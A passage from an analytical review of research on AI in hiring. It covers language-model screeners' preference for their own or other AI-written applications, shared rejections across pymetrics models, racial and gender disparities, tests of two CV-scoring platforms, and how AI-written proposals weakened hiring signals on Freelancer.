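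After this adjustment, six of the nine models had a bias of 67 to 82 points against human-written summaries. The bias was 28 points for the smaller Mistral-7B, about 12 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and close to zero for a Llama model with 1 billion. The estimates vary with the analysis. Another regression in the same paper gives 88 points for GPT-4o, and a 2025 conference abstract by Xu and colleagues reported a maximum of 92.

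In the second quality check, 18 people chose the better summary in each pair without knowing who had written it. Three people judged each of six match-ups, with 30 pairs per match-up. This sample is too small to support firm conclusions. In one comparison between two models, the 95% confidence interval for the bias ran from −22 to 39 points. In another it ran from 12.4 to 13.4, which seems far too narrow, since changing one of the 30 choices would move a selection rate by more than 3 points.

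### Writing a summary and polishing one

The two summaries described the same person but contained different facts. The models wrote from the whole résumé, so they could add details that the applicant had mentioned only below the summary. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant asks for a customer-service job and mentions a friendly attitude, while GPT-4o's version lists two languages, four previous occupations and a degree. A recruiter who saw only these two texts could reasonably choose GPT-4o's.

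Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another version, in which they told the models to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing information. The table converts their regression results for both versions into the number of times in 100 that each model would choose its own text over the applicant's.

| Model | Wrote a new summary | Polished the applicant's summary |
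|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 89 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 63 |

For the first six models, polishing produced a bias of 47 to 69 points instead of 67 to 82, so added facts probably account for part of the original result. A large preference remains without them. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

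### What "23% to 60% more likely" means

Xu and colleagues then simulated a shortlist. They gave the screener two summaries for each of five people in one occupation, the applicant's own and one that the screener had written. The screener had to choose four of the ten summaries. They repeated this 30 times for each of 24 occupations, with three different screeners. An unbiased screener would choose two summaries of each kind on average.

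They report that applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. The paper gives no formula for these percentages, which could be either a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Because the screener always fills four places from five summaries of each kind, the chances under each reading can be worked out:

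| Reading | Reported as 23% | Reported as 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | 44% with the model, 36% without | 49% with the model, 31% without |
| Difference in percentage points | 51.5% with the model, 28.5% without | 70% with the model, 10% without |

The second reading is more likely because the paper's chart labels these results as self-preference bias, which the paper defines as a difference between two selection rates. On that reading, AI users in the most affected occupation were seven times as likely to be shortlisted as people who wrote their own applications.

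The simulation still exaggerates what a real applicant could gain by using AI. Each person who used AI competed against a copy of themselves who had not, so many places were decided by style that would be decided by differences in experience in a real pool. The screener again saw only summaries, and the models that wrote them were free to add facts from the whole résumé.

### Three screeners with the same favourite

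The comparisons with human writing cannot show that a model favours its own text in particular. Each screener compared the applicant's summary only with one the screener had written, so a general preference for AI writing would produce the same result. For example, GPT-4o never compared a human summary with one by DeepSeek-V3.

Pagan and colleagues report that *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025) found that language models scored text written by language models above human text in several kinds of decision. If screeners prefer AI writing of any kind, an applicant who uses a different model from the screener may get much of the advantage that Xu and colleagues attribute to using the same one, and the disadvantage would fall on applicants who write without AI.

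Choices between two AI-written summaries are a better test of self-preference. In Xu and colleagues' raw results, GPT-4o chose its own summary over Llama 3.3-70B's 73% of the time but over DeepSeek-V3's only 31% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own over GPT-4o's 64% of the time and over Llama's 84%. Llama also preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, so DeepSeek-V3's were the favourite of all three screeners. After the adjustment for text quality, DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries only 54% to 57% of the time, and Llama had no clear preference. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

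The two kinds of preference are easier to tell apart in the results for polished summaries. The table shows how often each screener would choose its own version over another model's, after the same adjustment.

| Screener | Own version over GPT-4o's | Own version over DeepSeek-V3's | Own version over Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | – | 54% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 67% | 53% | – |

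All three screeners, including GPT-4o, chose the versions polished by GPT-4o least often. GPT-4o chose its own version over Llama's 37% of the time, and Llama chose GPT-4o's version over its own 33% of the time. Self-preference can explain the 4-point difference, but not why both screeners usually chose Llama's version. For the other two pairs of models, switching the screener from one model in the pair to the other changed the win rate by only 1 and 7 points.

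### Eleven writer models and nine screeners

Pagan and colleagues tested many more combinations, with full cover letters and specific jobs. They chose ten job postings, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and 50 CVs for each, half of them a close match for the job and half a weaker but still relevant match. Nine of the eleven writer models were hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and these nine also screened applications. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. The screeners produced 414,000 scores for CVs alone, letters alone and both together.

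The researchers measured a screener's preference by comparing its score for each letter with its average score across all eleven letters for the same candidate and job. A gap of +0.45 means that the screener rated a writer model's letters 0.45 points above that average on the ten-point scale.

When the screeners read only the letter, the average gap ranged from +0.45 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B. That 0.98-point range is about half the 1.89-point difference between the average scores of strong and weaker candidates. When the screeners also read the CV, the largest average gap in a writer's favour fell to 0.12 points, while strong and weaker candidates were 2.12 points apart. Every screener marked down both laptop models.

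The order of the other writer models depended on whether the screener read the letter alone or with the CV. GPT-4o-mini's letters had a gap of +0.44 alone but −0.05 with the CV. GPT-5-mini's gap rose from −0.12 to +0.12 when the CV was included, which put it level with Gemini 3.5 Flash at the top. An applicant choosing the best writer model would therefore need to know which documents the employer's screener reads.

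These preferences persist when no model judges its own work. The researchers compared every pair of writer models using only screeners that had written neither letter. With the CV included, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each won 56% of these comparisons on average, DeepSeek-R1-8B won 42% and Llama-3.1-8B won 36%.

### How much is self-preference?

Pagan and colleagues also report self-preference, which they measure by the gap a screener gives its own letters. But if other screeners also favor those letters, part of that gap is a shared preference. The table separates shared preference from self-preference for the three models with the largest reported self-preference when the CV was included. The middle column is calculated from each model's average gap across all nine screeners.

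| Writer model | Gap when it was its own screener | Average gap from the other eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

The other screeners share almost all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's apparent preference for its own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash has a clearer preference for its own letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters almost exactly its average score.

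If nine employers each used a different one of these screeners, an applicant who sent all of them letters written by DeepSeek V4 Flash would gain 0.22 points at the employer that screens with the same model and an average of 0.09 at each of the others, or about 0.9 in total. Only 0.13 of that comes from self-preference. Most of the gain comes from using a model whose letters score well across screeners, so knowing which employer uses which screener would help the applicant little. An applicant who used Llama-3.1-8B would lose points at all nine employers.

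If an employer switched from screening with DeepSeek V4 Flash to using the average of all nine screeners, the advantage of that model's letters would fall from 0.22 to 0.10. If it switched from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the advantage of that model's letters would fall only from 0.14 to 0.12.

Averaging the screeners' rankings would help less the more those rankings correlate. If nine screeners' rankings of the same letters have an average correlation of r, averaging them leaves √((1 + 8r) ÷ 9) of the original spread between letters. At the correlation of 0.63 given earlier for letters alone, 82% of the spread would remain. At 0.27, the correlation when screeners also read the CV, 59% would remain. Averaging therefore removes a larger share of the writer model's influence when the screeners read the CV. Some of the reduction would come from averaging out random variation rather than preferences.

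An employer could also choose a single screener that is less affected by the writer model. Pagan and colleagues measured this effect by adding up how far each of the eleven writers' average ranks was from the middle rank. A screener that put the writers in the same order for every candidate would score 30. With the CV included, scores ranged from 6.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 14.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. But when the screeners read only letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most affected of the nine, with 11.2. An employer would therefore have to test a screener on the documents it will read in practice.

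DeepSeek V3.2's rankings also show that screeners do not simply favour models from their own company. With the CV included, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked two OpenAI writers, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, highest. DeepSeek-R1-8B, from its own developer, was one of the two writers it ranked lowest.

### How many candidates change places

Pagan and colleagues also measured how many candidates' outcomes these gaps would change. They had each screener rank the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone. They then gave the top 25 letters by one writer model and the bottom 25 letters by another, and checked who was in the top 25 after the screener had read both the CVs and the letters.

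Even when all 50 candidates used the same writer model, an average of 8.2% of the top 25, or about two people, fell into the bottom half. In the worst combination, where the top half used Llama-3.1-8B and the bottom half used DeepSeek V3.2, a further 7.3%, or 1.8 people, lost their places. With the most affected screeners, this additional loss reached 12.8%, or 3.2 people.

This arrangement disadvantages every strong candidate and helps every weaker one. In a real pool, some strong candidates would also use the favoured model, so the net effect would probably be smaller. But the experiment passed half of the candidates, while many employers interview a much smaller share, so it does not show how many people would change places with a stricter cutoff.

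Pagan and colleagues argue that the burden falls on people who cannot pay for AI and so have only models that run on a laptop, but this is doubtful because companies also offer free chatbots. The free option in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues was GPT-4o-mini, one of the hosted models that did well in Pagan and colleagues' experiment when screeners read only letters. The two laptop models are also much smaller than most of the hosted ones, so their low scores may be due to worse writing. Pagan and colleagues had no human ratings of the letters to check this against.

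Their experiment also leaves out letters written by people. They suggest that applicants who do not use AI face a larger disadvantage, citing Xu and Laurito. That may be right, but the earlier experiments give no reliable estimate of that disadvantage for a full application with a CV and a job description. None of these experiments tested a commercial screening product.

### Why a model might prefer its own text

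One proposed cause is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text without a label. For this explanation, Xu and colleagues rely on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. That paper found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own output to some extent, and that models better at this showed more self-preference.

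Two of Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but both could occur without a model recognising its own text. Larger models showed more bias, but they may write better summaries or have a stronger preference for polished prose. Telling screeners to ignore whether a human or an AI had written a résumé reduced the bias, but the instruction concerned AI writing in general, so it could also weaken a preference for any AI's text. Self-recognition also cannot explain why GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

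Labels can also affect a model's judgment, independently of anything the model recognises in the text. According to Pagan and colleagues, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025) found that attaching a model's name to a text could shift preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who had written it. Claude favoured text labelled as Claude's, while Gemini favoured text falsely attributed to Claude. However, applications seldom name the model that wrote them, so this effect is unlikely to explain much in hiring.

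Pagan and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that screeners give higher scores to letters with certain features and some models' letters have more of those features. They measured 19 features, including length, readability and emotional tone, and estimated how much each one raised or lowered a letter's score. All nine screeners gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement. This resemblance had nearly three times the effect of readability, which had the next largest positive effect. GPT-4o-mini's letters resembled the advertisement more than any other model's, which helps to explain why they did so well when screeners were given only the letters. All the screeners also gave higher scores to longer letters, and DeepSeek-R1-8B's were the shortest.

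Some of the reward for letters that resemble the advertisement may reflect the candidates' qualifications. Candidates whose CVs match a job well tend to have letters that match it too. This part of the analysis did not adjust for candidates' qualifications, so it cannot show how much an applicant would gain by copying phrases from the advertisement.

The researchers also tested whether screeners respond to anything about a writer model beyond these features. The job, the candidate's CV score and the screener's usual strictness together explained 90.6% of the variation in scores when screeners saw the CV and letter. Adding the writer model's identity raised this to 91.1%, and adding the measured text features instead raised it to 91.0%. The features therefore capture nearly everything the writer's identity would add.

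This makes a shared but unexplained reaction to particular models unlikely. It is weaker evidence against self-recognition, because the analysis pools all nine screeners and estimates one effect for each writer. If each screener favoured only its own letters, averaging across screeners would hide most of that preference. A direct test would be to rewrite a model's letters in another style and check whether the model still favoured them.

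A screener's general preferences can also work against its own letters. Nine models both wrote and screened. When screeners read only letters, GPT-4o-mini favored its own style the least relative to the average screener, even though the nine screeners as a group favored that style the most. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini favored its own style the most, though the group favored it the least. Both patterns nearly disappeared when the screeners also read the CV.

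### Gender in AI-written résumés

A writer model may also change what a screener can infer about the applicant. *Automating inequality?* (2026), a study in PNAS, examined gender in both résumé writing and screening. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned a gender in the instructions, so differences between the résumés could not come from differences between real applicants.

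After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if the résumés were evenly split by gender. An employer that removes names and pronouns before screening may therefore leave signs of gender in AI-written text. The classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a screener responds to those signs.

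Women's and men's screening scores were nearly equal on average, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. A check that averages over all jobs could miss both differences. Women who apply only for jobs in one male-dominated occupation might face the same disadvantage repeatedly, although the size of the differences varied between models.

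The models' pay recommendations also differed by gender in some occupations. According to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the biases accumulate from résumé drafting through preselection. A woman could be affected first by what the writer model emphasises and then by how the screener scores it. The experiments used English and a US setting, and did not follow real applicants.

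Giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in what they wrote, but not all of the differences in how they judged it. With little information, a model has to invent more of the résumé, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Real applicants usually supply an employment history, so the baseline experiment may overstate how much gender shapes their résumés. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' polishing test, models favoured their own text less when they had to keep to what the applicant had written.

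## Records from hiring systems in use

Experiments can show that language models agree about the same applications, but not how often employers reject the same real people. The best evidence on these shared rejections comes from pymetrics, the vendor whose software scored applicants on online games. Its models read no text, so its records show the effects of employers sharing a vendor, but not of AI-written applications. Privacy International has tested two platforms that do read CVs, but with only two applicants.

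### Earlier measurements of shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of shared failure that the pymetrics study later built on. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, so a ratio above 1 means more shared failure than expected by chance. Models trained on one shared sample of data generally had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples from the same source, even though their error rates were almost the same.

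Sharing a base model had mixed effects on shared failures. In a test that involved spotting jewellery in celebrity photographs, models built on CLIP, a large image model, shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. Models shared more failures when developers left the base unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained all of it. Two hiring vendors that build on the same language model may therefore reject different people, depending on how much each has changed it.

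*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets, which covered emotions in faces, spoken commands and the sentiment of written text. On one set of spoken commands, the systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent. Shared failures were more common than independence would predict in every dataset.

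Improving one product seldom helped the people whom all the products had failed. When Amazon's sentiment system improved on one dataset, it corrected 303 errors, none of them on a text that both rivals had also misclassified. Across all the products that improved, errors shared by all the products made up 27% of those a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

These tasks have known answers, so the researchers could count mistakes as well as rejections. But the baseline treats every case as equally hard, and three systems that have nothing in common can all fail on a muffled recording. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty because a case that is hard for one system or person may be easy for another. They also compared medical software with dermatologists who had judged the same skin images. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even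 more than the software's, so agreement above the baseline is not limited to algorithms.

### How pymetrics made its recommendations

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics took game data from at least 50 current employees in the role and trained a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. A score above 0.5 normally led to a recommendation, though some employers preferred finer grades, such as five tiers.

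Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Two employers could therefore agree about an applicant because their models were similar or because both models used results from the same session. If an applicant played badly because of a headache, every pymetrics employer they applied to for most of a year would receive those results. Training separate models does not remove this kind of error. Letting applicants play again for each application would make employers' errors more independent, even if all the employers used one model.

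The 4.2 million applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the repeated rejections therefore came from different models that one vendor had trained in the same way. In an account by Stanford University (2026), Bommasani said the algorithms were "much more likely to act identically" than independent companies, referring to their recommendations rather than how they were built.

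### How often people failed everywhere

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The table compares these rates with a rough estimate of what they would be if rejections were independent, calculated from the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

| Applications sent | People | Recommended for none | Expected if decisions were independent |
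|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 522 | 4% | 0.02% |

Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, based on the rejection rate of each position that people applied to. The observed share of people rejected everywhere they applied was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The difference is too large to depend on the exact baseline. Even if every position rejected half its applicants, independent decisions would leave only 6% of people rejected everywhere after four applications and 0.1% after ten.

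The 4% is only about 21 people, because 84% of applicants sent only one application and very few sent ten. Independent decisions would have excluded fewer than one person, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But people who apply to ten positions served by one vendor may be unusual, so 4% is a poor estimate of what would happen if everyone did so. The 10% figure is more reliable because it is based on about 3,600 people.

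Both figures count positions, not employers. The average employer in the records had 11 positions, so some of these people may have failed several times at the same company. That is less serious than being shut out of several companies, and less surprising, since one company's jobs may call for similar people.

### Running applicants through every model

People who fail everywhere may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. To check, Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game data through 495 models. Results came back for 939 applicants, and each was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11% of the total.

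But no one can apply for every job, and approval from a model for warehouse work is of little use to someone who wants to be an analyst. So the researchers also simulated a wide but more realistic search, in which each applicant was screened by the models that had screened people with overlapping applications. For example, if one person had applied only to a bank, and another had applied to that bank and an insurer, the insurer's model was added to the first person's set. The average set contained 145 models, whereas the average applicant had actually been screened by 1.23.

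The researchers then drew models at random from each set. It took 25 draws to bring systemic exclusion below 0.1%, but would have taken 10 if the models had decided independently.

Someone with the average 58.2% chance of passing each model has a 93% chance of at least one recommendation after three applications, so the figure of 25 is not a guide for a typical job seeker. A rate of 0.1% is less than one person in a sample of 939, so the figure depends on the few applicants whom most models reject. The applicant who passed only 52 of the 495 models would still have about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models drawn at random. A recommendation only gets an application as far as a recruiter, so reaching an interview would take more applications.

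### Other reasons for repeated rejection

The independence baseline does not account for lasting differences between applicants, including differences in ability, which could produce the observed rates without any shared software. Suppose 12% of applicants have a 90% chance of rejection wherever they apply, and the other 88% have a chance of about 35%. The average rejection rate is then 41.8%, as in the pymetrics records. If every employer uses its own methods and decides independently about each person, 9% of people who apply to four positions are rejected everywhere, as are 4% of those who apply to ten.

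The 12% could be people who would do badly in most of these jobs, or people whom most of the models misjudge. Running applicants through all the models does not show which explanation is right, because each person's game data stayed the same from model to model.

The way people search for work could also raise the observed rate. People who get a job will probably stop applying, while those who keep failing screens may carry on. People with many applications would then have more rejections than average even if employers decided independently. The simulated searches avoid this problem because the researchers chose how many models each applicant faced.

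In an interview for Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, suggests that employers let a random group of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. That would show how often the screener rejects people who would have been good at the job. If several employers using the same vendor did this, they could also find out whether their screeners wrongly reject the same people.

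### A comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the extra rejections may be specific to centralised screening. They rely mainly on a correspondence experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used algorithms, but not all from one vendor. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the results, the rate of systemic exclusion was close to the independence baseline.

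| Applications sent | Fictitious applicants | Independence baseline | No callback from any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences go in both directions, and a statistical test found no significant departure from independence. But the design of the experiment makes that result likely whatever software the companies used. Kline and colleagues wanted to measure discrimination, so they made the résumés equally appealing apart from features such as race, gender and age. Differences in skill and experience lead employers to agree about real applicants, but the fictitious applicants gave them little reason to prefer the same people.

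The experiment also seldom sent the same résumé to two jobs. Bommasani and colleagues tracked an "applicant" across companies by grouping résumés that shared a name and a short list of other features, such as an associate degree or membership of a political club. The home address and anything else not on the list could change. A screener that rejected one version of a work history might therefore receive a different version the next time. Pymetrics models, by contrast, received the same game data for an applicant every time within the 330 days.

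Discrimination could still have caused repeated rejection, since the grouped résumés kept the same name, race and gender. But the 2022 paper on shared failure points out that Kline and colleagues traced 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions to 21% of the firms, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one company would often not have faced it at the next.

The two datasets also differ in the jobs and countries they cover, and a callback from an employer is harder to get than a pass from pymetrics. The baseline adjusts for different pass rates but not for how much the applicants differ. A fairer comparison would follow real people who apply to similar jobs, some screened by one vendor and others by unrelated vendors or by recruiters.

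### Racial differences hidden in the average

Under US guidance, a selection process has an adverse impact if a group's selection rate falls significantly below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. Across all pymetrics positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had also found no cause for concern.

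An average over many jobs can hide large differences between groups in each job. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, while the finance model recommends 40 and 60. Each group's overall recommendation rate is 60%, but in finance the Black rate is two-thirds of the white rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the problem with a similar pair of jobs.

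Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who tried at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
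| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The researchers adjusted these counts for the number of positions they tested, since some would appear to have an adverse impact by chance. Without the adjustment, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The number of people affected is probably higher than the table shows, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

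The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she says someone in poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. The models were also trained on data from each client's existing staff, who may not have been diverse. Neither explanation has been tested, and Bana says, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

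The data do not support Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias", because the researchers did not observe how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The models could have been more or less biased than the recruiters they assisted. Fortune (2026) reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

Adverse impact and systemic exclusion are also separate problems. Nearly 90% of the positions tested were below the threshold for adverse impact on Black applicants, so Black applicants disadvantaged by a model at one employer would not necessarily be disadvantaged at the next. A person can be rejected everywhere for reasons unrelated to race. In the 2022 experiments on census data, shared failures were much more pronounced for particular individuals than for racial groups. An employer that checks only for group differences could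 miss those individuals.

### Two platforms that read CVs

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score CVs against a job posting (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Two staff members, one for a legal officer role and one for a technologist role, each created ten identical listings. Each wrote a plain CV and had ChatGPT produce another, then submitted both versions once to every listing. The ten scores for each CV show how much the software's scoring varies, but the test covers only two people and two jobs.

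The CVs from ChatGPT scored higher than the human ones for both roles on both platforms. On Talenteria, the technologist's own CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, while the ChatGPT version scored 4.57 nine times and 4.4 once, even though it had a placeholder in square brackets where the degree should have been. Privacy International reports a gap of 3.67 points on Talenteria, but this compares the highest score for a ChatGPT CV with the lowest for a human one, so it overstates the usual difference.

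The staff members gave ChatGPT the whole job posting and told it to use that information, while their own CVs listed only education and work experience. The result therefore does not show that the platforms favour AI writing in itself. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) says that it does not intentionally favour AI-written CVs and that a CV tailored to the posting may score well because it contains more matching terms. This explanation fits the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, in which all nine screeners gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement.

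Self-preference could also have contributed. Talenteria disclosed that its screener used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation at the time, so the writer and screener models came from the same developer. To separate the possible causes, the test would have needed a CV that a person had tailored to the posting and another written by a different company's model.

### What inconsistent scores mean for correlation

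On Talenteria, identical copies of the legal officer's own CV scored from 5.5 to 7.23. Two of the ten scores were below 6, the cutoff that Privacy International chose for a later test. On Manatal, the same ChatGPT CV for the technologist role scored 55% on one submission and 78% on another. In 16 of Talenteria's AI-run video interviews, all with scripted answers, the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

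Randomness like this can protect an applicant from being rejected everywhere. Suppose three employers use Talenteria with a cutoff of 6, and the legal officer's CV has a 20% chance of scoring below 6 each time. The chance that all three reject it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the screener always gave the CV the same score, either all three employers would reject it or none would.

The protection applies only to people near the cutoff. None of the technologist's ten scores came close to the cutoff of 6, so three employers using it would almost certainly all have rejected the CV. The ChatGPT version scored higher but would also have failed.

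The same person's scores can vary noticeably even when employers' scores are highly correlated. A range of 1.73 points among ten scores suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If lasting differences between applicants have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they account for 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 0.5²), or 90%, of the variation in scores, and two employers' scores for the same applicants would have a correlation of 0.9. If that standard deviation were only 0.5 points, the correlation would be 0.5. Privacy International tested too few people to show which case is more realistic.

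The tests used free trials of both platforms, which may have caused some of the faults. With the cutoff set at 6, all ten technologist applications scored too low, but Talenteria moved only two of them to the rejected folder. Talenteria says it has since changed its scoring, moved to OpenAI's GPT-5 family and let recruiters override scores. Manatal did not reply.

Talenteria's reply also shows why the number of vendors is a poor measure of algorithmic monoculture. Some of its customers can choose which OpenAI model to use, so two employers with the same vendor may have different screeners. Employers may also use the same OpenAI model through different vendors without knowing it. The platform releases a new version about once a month, so an applicant could face a different screener at the same employer a few weeks later.

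The employers that spoke to the ICO used automated screening mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate and early-career roles, so a new graduate who sends out dozens of applications may be screened by several such systems. No known public study has followed the same real applicants through several employers' language-model screeners. Bommasani told Smith that outsiders can rarely use hiring software without buying it, and that its effects are hard to detect in general labour-market data.

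## Field data on AI-written applications and hiring signals

Privacy International tested two applicants, while studies of online job platforms cover millions of real applications, and some record which ones a language model drafted. In nearly all of these studies, people read the applications, so the results show how employers respond to AI writing but not how AI screeners do.

### Why a tailored letter can be informative

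A hiring signal is an observable feature of an application that helps the employer judge the applicant's ability or interest. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal can be informative even if it has no value in itself, as long as the people the employer wants can produce it more easily than everyone else can.

Suppose a job is worth $100 to any programmer, and a letter tailored to it raises the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, so the letter is worth $10. A programmer who knows the subject can write it with $5 worth of time, while one who doesn't would need $15 worth just to work out what the job involves. Only the first will write one, so a tailored letter identifies the better programmer. It can also signal interest, because someone who badly wants the job gains more from the same effort.

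If a writer model produces the letter for a few cents, both programmers send one and the employer learns nothing from it. Asking for a better letter doesn't help, because a writer model can meet a higher standard for the same price.

### The price employers put on tailoring

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer, a marketplace for contract work. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications submitted for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consists of a price and a short written proposal.

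To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five asked whether the proposal engaged with this particular job, for example whether the worker understood its goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific scores counted double, but were set to zero if the proposal was a near-copy of another by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. The researchers also recorded how long workers took to apply after opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

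| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per extra point, among workers hired | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The fall from $26 to $15 understates the change, because scores also became more spread out. The effect of each point of tailoring on employers' choices fell by about 65%. The wider spread also means that similarity among proposals does not explain why employers lost interest, even though different models tend to give similar answers to the same request.

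Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually produced a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Among proposals drafted with Freelancer's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers cannot see it, and they could no longer reliably infer it from the proposal.

If Llama 4, the language model used as the grader, gave high marks to AI-written text for its style, the scores would become less informative after ChatGPT's release even if employers could still see real differences. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because a second study of the same platform measured tailoring by counting shared words and found a similar fall.

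### A simulated market without the signal

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring without the proposals. Employers in the simulation saw only each worker's price and a few facts such as country and platform reputation. The researchers could not observe ability, so they inferred it from the effort and prices workers chose.

Without proposals, employers hired workers in the most able fifth 19% less often and workers in the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers also tended to need a higher price to take a job, which hurt their chances once price mattered more. Among the most able fifth, the chance of being hired fell by 24% for those who needed the highest prices. The average winning price fell by 5%, from $108 to $103. Employers were about as well off as before because lower prices offset the weaker hires, while workers'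 total gains from the market fell by 4%.

The simulation probably overstates how much had changed by 2024, because it removes the signal completely when real employers still gave tailoring some weight.

### The launch of a writing tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye) uses the launch of Freelancer's AI Bid Writer on 19 April 2023 to estimate the effect of AI writing. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate that effect, because many other things changed on the platform. Only workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use the tool. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare how applications changed among 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among those with access is an effect of the tool.

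OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, which could have affected the groups differently. The researchers assume that its effect had settled within a month. Workers with access also sent about nine times as many applications per active week as those without, though both groups had tailored their letters to a similar degree before the launch.

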